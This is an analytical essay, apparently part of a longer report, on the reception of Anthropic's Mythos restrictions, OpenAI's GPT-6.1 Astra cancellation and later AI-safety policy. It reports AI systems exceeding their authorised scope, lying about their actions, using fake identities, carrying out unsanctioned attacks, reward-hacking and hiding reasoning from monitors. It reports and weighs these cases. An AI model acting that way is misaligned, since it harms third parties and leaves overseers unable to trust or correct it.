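flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a security blog, compares the press coverage with the system card. The word "thousands" appears once in its 244 pages, and there it refers to transcripts that Anthropic reviewed, not to flaws. The section on security has no count of newly found flaws at all. The post is on weaker ground in calling Glasswing regulatory capture, since Glasswing was a private arrangement with no regulator to capture, although it did give large companies a tool that their smaller competitors lacked.

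Newport went further in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, arguing that people should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves". He thought early outside tests suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. This is a very heavy discount but not outright rejection, because he offered a rival explanation that someone with access to the model could test.

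### What independent tests found

The AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older ones. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

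A month later, a newer version took over the same network in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second network, built to resemble industrial control systems, where every earlier model had failed.

These results are strong evidence against Newport's explanation, because a model that Anthropic had merely tuned for a few benchmarks would be unlikely to do so much better than Opus 4.6 on a government tester's network. But the tests do not show that Mythos Preview could break into a bank. The institute stressed that nobody was defending the network and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

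Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit (a working method of using it). An attacker needs to do both, but much of the argument had conflated them. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (range 3 to 13) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). Because these ranges are wide, the evidence that Mythos Preview beat the trend is firmer than the evidence that it beat GPT-5.5. Some critics had called the two models equal based on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

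Epoch AI could not establish how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but they were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use. The best counter-example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that the others had missed. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and one of the most heavily checked in the world, so other software may have more flaws left to find.

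Khlaaf was therefore right to ask for a comparison with existing tools, and Anthropic's claim of a leap in finding flaws remains unproven. But the case for restricting the model did not depend on that claim. If earlier models could already find flaws but rarely turn them into attacks, a model that does the second step well gives attackers an ability they lacked.

### What happened to the flaws

Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws its models find in open-source software. A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

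| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". He suspected "something fishy" about the data. A more ordinary explanation for the low share of patches is that maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to understand each report, write a repair and test it. By November they had responded to 71% of the reports. Anthropic says the bottleneck on its side is human review.

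By November, Khlaaf's question about false positives also had an answer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, which leaves a false-positive rate of about 6%. That rate is impressive, but it makes the findings look better than they are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a confirmed finding may duplicate a known flaw or be one that the maintainer will never fix. Anthropic hired the firms itself and prioritized the findings that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the more than 31,000 candidates they have not reviewed.

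The model also overrated the severity of its findings. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined flaws that maintainers had also rated and found a larger gap. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own records. He also found that those records were inconsistent, with 421 repaired flaws on the summary page and 202 in the detailed list. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many findings were duplicates.

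Secrecy about unrepaired flaws is hard to avoid, because criminals could exploit any that were published. Anthropic's partial solution is to publish a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details that nobody can use to work them out. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one published months before. A match proves that Anthropic did not invent or rewrite the finding after publishing the hash, but not that the flaw was serious.

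### "Scare, hype, release"

On 9 June, two months after the warning, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that both run on the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards. Programs called classifiers detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and in most cases pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in these safeguards. At least 95% of sessions did not use the weaker model.

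Gary Marcus wrote scornfully in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that a model once described as too dangerous to release was now available to anyone "for the right price". Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply in the meantime. He noted that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement of 2019 now worked at Anthropic, and accused them of repeating the same strategy, "Scare, hype, release", for seven years.

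That nothing terrible had happened by June is weak evidence against the warning, as it was with GPT-2, because only a few dozen organisations had the model. A sincere staged release would also look from outside like the pattern Marcus describes, since a developer that wants time for repairs will warn people, wait and then publish. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Glasswing was meant to let partners repair their software before this model or a similar one became widely available, so a later release did not contradict the warning.

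Marcus could have put more weight on the unfinished repairs. Less than three weeks before the release, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, so the company was relying on its classifiers rather than on finished repairs. Anyone who got past the classifiers would reach a model of the class that Anthropic had called too dangerous in April, while most of those flaws were still open. Anthropic told Axios that outsiders had tried to defeat the safeguards before launch.

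Two other disputes followed within days. Anthropic had secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research, and researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". The company withdrew the policy, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The complaint was fair, since a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell a hidden restriction from a lack of ability. Then, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both new models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had to switch both models off for everyone. The government evidently did not think the danger was only advertising, although its order cannot replace test results as evidence of danger.

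### Was computing power the real reason?

Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could not handle the demand. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) describes this accusation growing louder by May as Anthropic's services became unreliable. Anthropic said that its only motive was safety. *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu) reports that OpenAI told investors the delay was due to limited computing power, but OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors' money. Gizmodo, which had less to gain, judged computing limits at least as important as safety.

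The prices give this theory some support. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it generated. In June, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, which was 60% less but still twice the price of Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview was evidently expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have had enough machines to offer it to everyone in April.

A shortage of computers does not explain the rest of the plan. A company short of capacity would normally sell it to the highest bidders, but Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of it for security work. A shortage also doesn't explain Fable 5's safeguards, since passing fewer than 5% of sessions to a cheaper model saves little. Both motives probably played a part. The shortage theory does make the decision weaker evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would then have given up little by restricting the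 model. The theory has no bearing on whether the model could hack, which the AI Security Institute had tested independently.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it was holding the model back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

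According to Kanchwala, the two evaluations on which the model had slipped tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions truthfully. For example, an assistant asked to book a flight might find the company's card locked, search a colleague's files for the code, and then falsely tell its manager that the colleague had agreed. The false report would hide the damage done by the search from the manager, who is the only person who could put it right.

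OpenAI gave the public far less evidence than Anthropic had in April. It published no long system card, and no customer or partner could try the model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

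Both of them welcomed the decision anyway. Barez called it "great news", but wanted independent oversight and more openness about how companies make such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision "one small step" and wanted enforceable rules led by governments. He didn't think slowing AI down was the issue, whereas Baronchelli wanted to slow deployment until developers had dealt with the risks. Baronchelli found it strange that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

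His comparison is persuasive about the principle but leaves out who sets the standard. Regulators tell carmakers how well brakes must work, while AI companies choose their own thresholds. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the underlying model as slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour and reports that it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, but Anthropic still released it. Without comparable scores, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard or had a much worse model.

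Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that OpenAI was right to scrap the model, but should not have been the one to decide. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and trailing companies had an even stronger incentive to ignore such problems. He expects people to say that OpenAI was scrapping the model to excite investors, and replies that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

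An outside test of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, strengthens his case. When the model launched, The Next Web (2026) reported that it had never tried to exceed its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests. The AI Security Institute published its own results on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. Jackson relates that, in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The results are harder to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

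### The model that came next

The cancellation was in effect a delay. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the original launch would have been. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the new model came with lower prices and stricter safeguards against hacking, which may hinder some legitimate security research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for deception.

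Barez worries that a model may improve on the tests it failed but keep the underlying fault. OpenAI's own tests cannot show whether this has happened. GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its scope in those tests, yet it carried out unsanctioned attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations. For this kind of fault, outside tests in unfamiliar situations are better evidence than a company's own tests.

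Models with strong hacking skills were already on the market by then. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, met the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The Next Web reports that OpenAI slowed the release for this reason and then relied on safeguards, as Anthropic had with Fable 5. The model refuses to write sample exploits, and safety systems can stop work that looks like an attack. A restriction like Glasswing therefore gives defenders months rather than years. In the seven months to November, they repaired about an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them.

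### Why the two decisions met different receptions

One likely reason is that Anthropic's warning about hacking skill also advertised its model's ability, whereas OpenAI was admitting that its assistant misreports what it has done, a defect that makes it hard to sell. In terms of the earlier Bayes example, a company has much less reason to falsely admit such a defect, so listeners can reasonably give the admission more weight.

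Money may also have affected the reception. Anthropic was supplying Mythos Preview to some of the world's richest companies while telling everyone else that it was too dangerous, whereas OpenAI did not sell GPT-6.1 Astra to anyone. By September, several security incidents had also made unauthorised behaviour by AI agents a familiar worry, and leaders of rival companies were calling for a slower pace. But the timing could have invited more suspicion, since OpenAI made its announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, who had recently called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

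These explanations are only hypotheses, because the two cases differ in all these respects at once, and also in who was commenting. Mythos Preview drew comments from security specialists who wanted data about flaws, while the Science Media Centre asked academics about oversight. GPT-6 Astra, whose release OpenAI had slowed because of its hacking ability, might be a better comparison. If the critics of Mythos Preview were just as scornful of that decision, the kind of danger would seem to matter more than the company. An experiment could provide a stronger test by describing the same invented model to every participant and varying only the reason for withholding it.

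### Employees who doubt that the next models can be released

In November, the same question came up about models the public had not seen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

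The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a false "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. A clean test record would then be weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

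The companies did not deny any of this in their replies to Mills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold models back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Readers have good reason to discount the report somewhat. The sources are anonymous, two dozen people are a small part of the two workforces, worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, and outsiders cannot test the models. But the charge of marketing is less plausible here than it was in April, because the sources said the companies may have nothing safe to sell, and several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with the risks.

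One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit only through particular products. That would make permanent what some people already feared from Glasswing, which Gizmodo described as an early glimpse of a future where only very rich organisations can use the best AI. It would also leave the most dangerous models with the fewest outside testers. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills notes that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most shocking safety failures, which withholding a model does nothing to prevent.

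## Has outright rejection changed what companies and governments do before release?

Outright rejection probably helped to remove one federal reporting requirement and may have discouraged politicians from proposing others. There is little sign that it has made any leading company drop a precaution. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because of its competitors, and OpenAI adopted stricter requirements in the same month that President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax in online posts. Two weeks after those posts, Trump signed a weak safety accord with six companies.

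### Why cause is hard to establish

People who reject AI-safety arguments could weaken precautions in several ways. Politicians who think a danger is imaginary may repeal a requirement meant to address it. A company that expects people to call its warnings hype may stop publishing them, or use a strong model internally without announcing it. Arguments about motives may leave less time for discussing test results, and groups that want the same audits may refuse to campaign together. Distrust could also improve precautions if nobody believes a company until it lets outsiders test its models.

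Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, too few for a meaningful comparison between developers who faced ridicule and those who did not. The effect of ridicule is also hard to separate from other pressures. In September 2026 alone, companies and officials were dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation, Trump's posts, a visit by the Chinese president and an election campaign.

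The reasons people give for a decision are useful evidence, but people choose them with an audience in mind. A company that had stopped believing in a danger might still find it more comfortable to blame its decision on rivals. Some decisions also leave no evidence. If a legislator's aide deletes a testing clause from a draft because colleagues would laugh at it, the clause won't appear in any database of bills.

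### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

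On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed that promise. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

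That argument depends on how much a careful company speeds up the race by staying in it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful company's best model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 3% chance. If the careful company pauses, the rival leads and the risk is 3%. If the careful company keeps competing and leads half the time, the average risk falls to 2%. But if competition rushes both companies and raises each model's risk by half, to 1.5% and 4.5%, the average is 3%, the same as if the careful company had paused.

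Scepticism may have contributed indirectly to the decision. Shapero reports that Anthropic had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, but none had formed. People who dismissed the risks helped prevent one, and probably also made regulation less likely. But even a rival that accepted every AI-safety argument would put Anthropic under the same pressure if it expected others to go ahead anyway. Competition therefore explains the decision better, and it is the reason Anthropic gave.

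Anthropic continued to take precautions after the change. It restricted Mythos Preview less than two months later and postponed a training run in November. But these were now choices, and outsiders could no longer point to a promise if the company chose differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that promise with regular risk reports, some outside review of them, and separate recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

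The loss matters more because such policies have influenced legislation. GovAI writes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so a company that removes a promise from its framework also reduces what California can hold it to.

The decision gave critics a new reason for distrust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. The organisers of the November statement against Anthropic also cited the change. Here the company's conduct led to distrust rather than the reverse, but researchers who only noted that the two occurred together could easily mistake which caused which.

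### OpenAI adds requirements

OpenAI, by contrast, strengthened its precautions that autumn. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the stronger safeguards that GPT-6 Astra required because of its "Critical" rating for hacking. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and published guidelines that covered training as well as release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls full safety cases "aspirational" because each more capable model may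 behave in ways that nobody has seen before.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described checks at three stages. The company's researchers are to keep a new model in a sandbox while they develop it, test and monitor it closely when staff begin to use it, and add protection against misuse when the public gets access. Checks made only at release could not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in.

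That incident is the most likely reason for the new requirements. OpenAI's agents had caused damage. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reported facts don't show whether the executives rejected the warnings outright or read them and misjudged the risk. OpenAI also needed to reassure investors, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion. Altman said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

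On 23 September 2026, nine days after Trump's posts, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. This is some evidence that public dismissal of the danger does not strongly discourage precautions. The posts could still have made OpenAI's requirements milder than they would otherwise have been, but nothing on record suggests it.

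### Where distrust may have helped

Distrust of companies' own tests may better explain a programme that OpenAI started on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The cooling-off periods directly address Karpf's complaint in September that evaluators might go easy on a company where they hoped to work.

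The timing does not prove that critics caused the programme, because Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in the same month and OpenAI may have been keeping up with a competitor. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive, so critics still had reason to ask for more. Few people would have noticed the difference without reporters and researchers who doubted the promise.

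Outright rejection is unlikely to have the same benefit, because it gives people no reason to want an inspector.

### What Washington dropped and what it kept

Trump ended a federal requirement to share safety test results in January 2025, when he repealed President Biden's order on AI. The 2024 Republican platform had argued that the order hindered innovation and that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". With the second objection, the party dismissed the order for its politics, as people do when they reject a class of arguments outright. But the phrase may have referred to the parts of the order on civil rights and discrimination. If so, the reporting requirement was repealed partly because it was in the same document as measures that AI ethics researchers wanted.

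US officials kept more of their safety work than their language suggested. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the centre continued to test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

A year later, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced systems, but did not publish the framework. On 9 September 2026, five days before Trump's "hoax" posts, a coalition of advocacy groups objected in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to new models. Officials who saw no danger would have little reason to review models early, although they might want access to use them. Because the process is confidential,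 outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews became stricter or more lenient after the posts.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. The text is less than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. They also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".

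The accord originally had no penalties or timetable. In December, the companies agreed on the following dates with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Step each company will take | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
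| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet all five deadlines and still release a model before its auditor had finished examining it.

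Public pressure best explains why the accord exists. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days after Trump's posts, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports the poll and describes scrutiny of the administration after AI agents hacked other companies, as well as local anger about data centres weeks before the midterm elections.

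The accord's weakness could have several causes. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and described AI as a race with China with no second place. This suggests that fear of losing to China mattered at least as much as the belief that the danger was a hoax. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

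The companies also wrote much of the safety agreement themselves. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg sent a draft to the other executives before the meeting, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Both men had spent years playing down fears of an AI takeover and, like any company leaders, had reason to prefer terms they could easily meet. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

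A voluntary agreement does not by itself show that a government rejects AI-safety arguments. The Biden administration, which took those arguments much more seriously than the Trump administration, also began with voluntary commitments in July 2023, including outside testing before release, and added a legal duty to share test results three months later. A better test of the Trump administration's attitude is whether the accord leads to similar legal requirements. The signatories left this open by writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

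The accord probably changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord's main effect before release may be on signatories that had done less outside testing, but nobody can measure that until the auditors publish.

### Attempts to override state laws

The main American laws on advanced models come from California and New York, and federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Many of its opponents were worried about children, artists or states' rights, so the vote does not show that all 99 senators accepted AI-safety arguments.

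In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House later proposed a national framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to the entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI policy. Congress had not enacted it by July 2026.

A company that files a different safety report in every state spends money without making its models any safer, which is a good reason to want one national rule. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If Congress did this, developers could have the same duties with less paperwork.

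If Congress cancelled the state laws and put nothing in their place, developers would no longer have to publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents. The White House framework comes closer to this, since it would leave enforcement to existing agencies with other duties. Its stated aim is innovation, and someone who accepts that AI is dangerous could still favour it because of the cost of regulation. The attempts at preemption are well documented, but their link to outright rejection of AI-safety arguments is only plausible. There is also no evidence that they have changed how a company prepared a particular release.

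### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

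The policy behind the American absence is older than Trump's posts, so the posts don't explain it well. The United States had already refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, where Vance spoke. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The White House summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists "the rejection of global governance" among the speech's themes, though a government can refuse to let other countries regulate its companies and still test every model at home.

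The companies' choices do not match their views on safety either. Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. A company that rejected outside testing on principle would have signed neither. Relations with the two governments, or the details of each text, probably explain the choices better.

International declarations on AI had already become milder. The 28 signatories at Bletchley in 2023 focused heavily on safety, whereas the New Delhi declaration emphasizes "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk, a US government technology news outlet, notes that this wording fits the Trump administration's position. American influence is a plausible cause, but many other governments also wanted AI investment and had their own reasons to avoid strict rules.

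### Effects that leave little trace

The argument over motives took up much of the public debate about Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute still tested the model, and Epoch AI still compared it with others, but the argument may have kept readers from hearing about the results. This is unproven, though a researcher could check it by counting how many articles on the model mentioned an outside test and how many discussed only Anthropic's reasons for the warning.

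Some evidence suggests that groups with similar aims fail to combine. AI ethics and AI safety researchers both wanted outside audits in 2023 but rarely campaigned together. The areas AFP lists from the White House accord are hacking, biological threats and chemical threats, which are all AI safety subjects. A joint campaign might have won audits for discrimination too, or it might have split over what auditors should look for. Whether it would have produced a stronger law is conjecture.

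The idea that ridicule makes companies keep quiet is also conjecture, although they have a motive. Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring political backlash, and an executive who expects both backlash and disbelief gains little by publishing another warning. But companies also withhold findings to protect trade secrets, avoid lawsuits or keep criminals from learning a method, and an outsider who sees only the silence cannot tell which reason applies.

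California's SB 53 may soon provide some evidence. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027. If the summary covers many more incidents than the companies have announced, researchers will at least know how many were not made public, and could ask the companies why.
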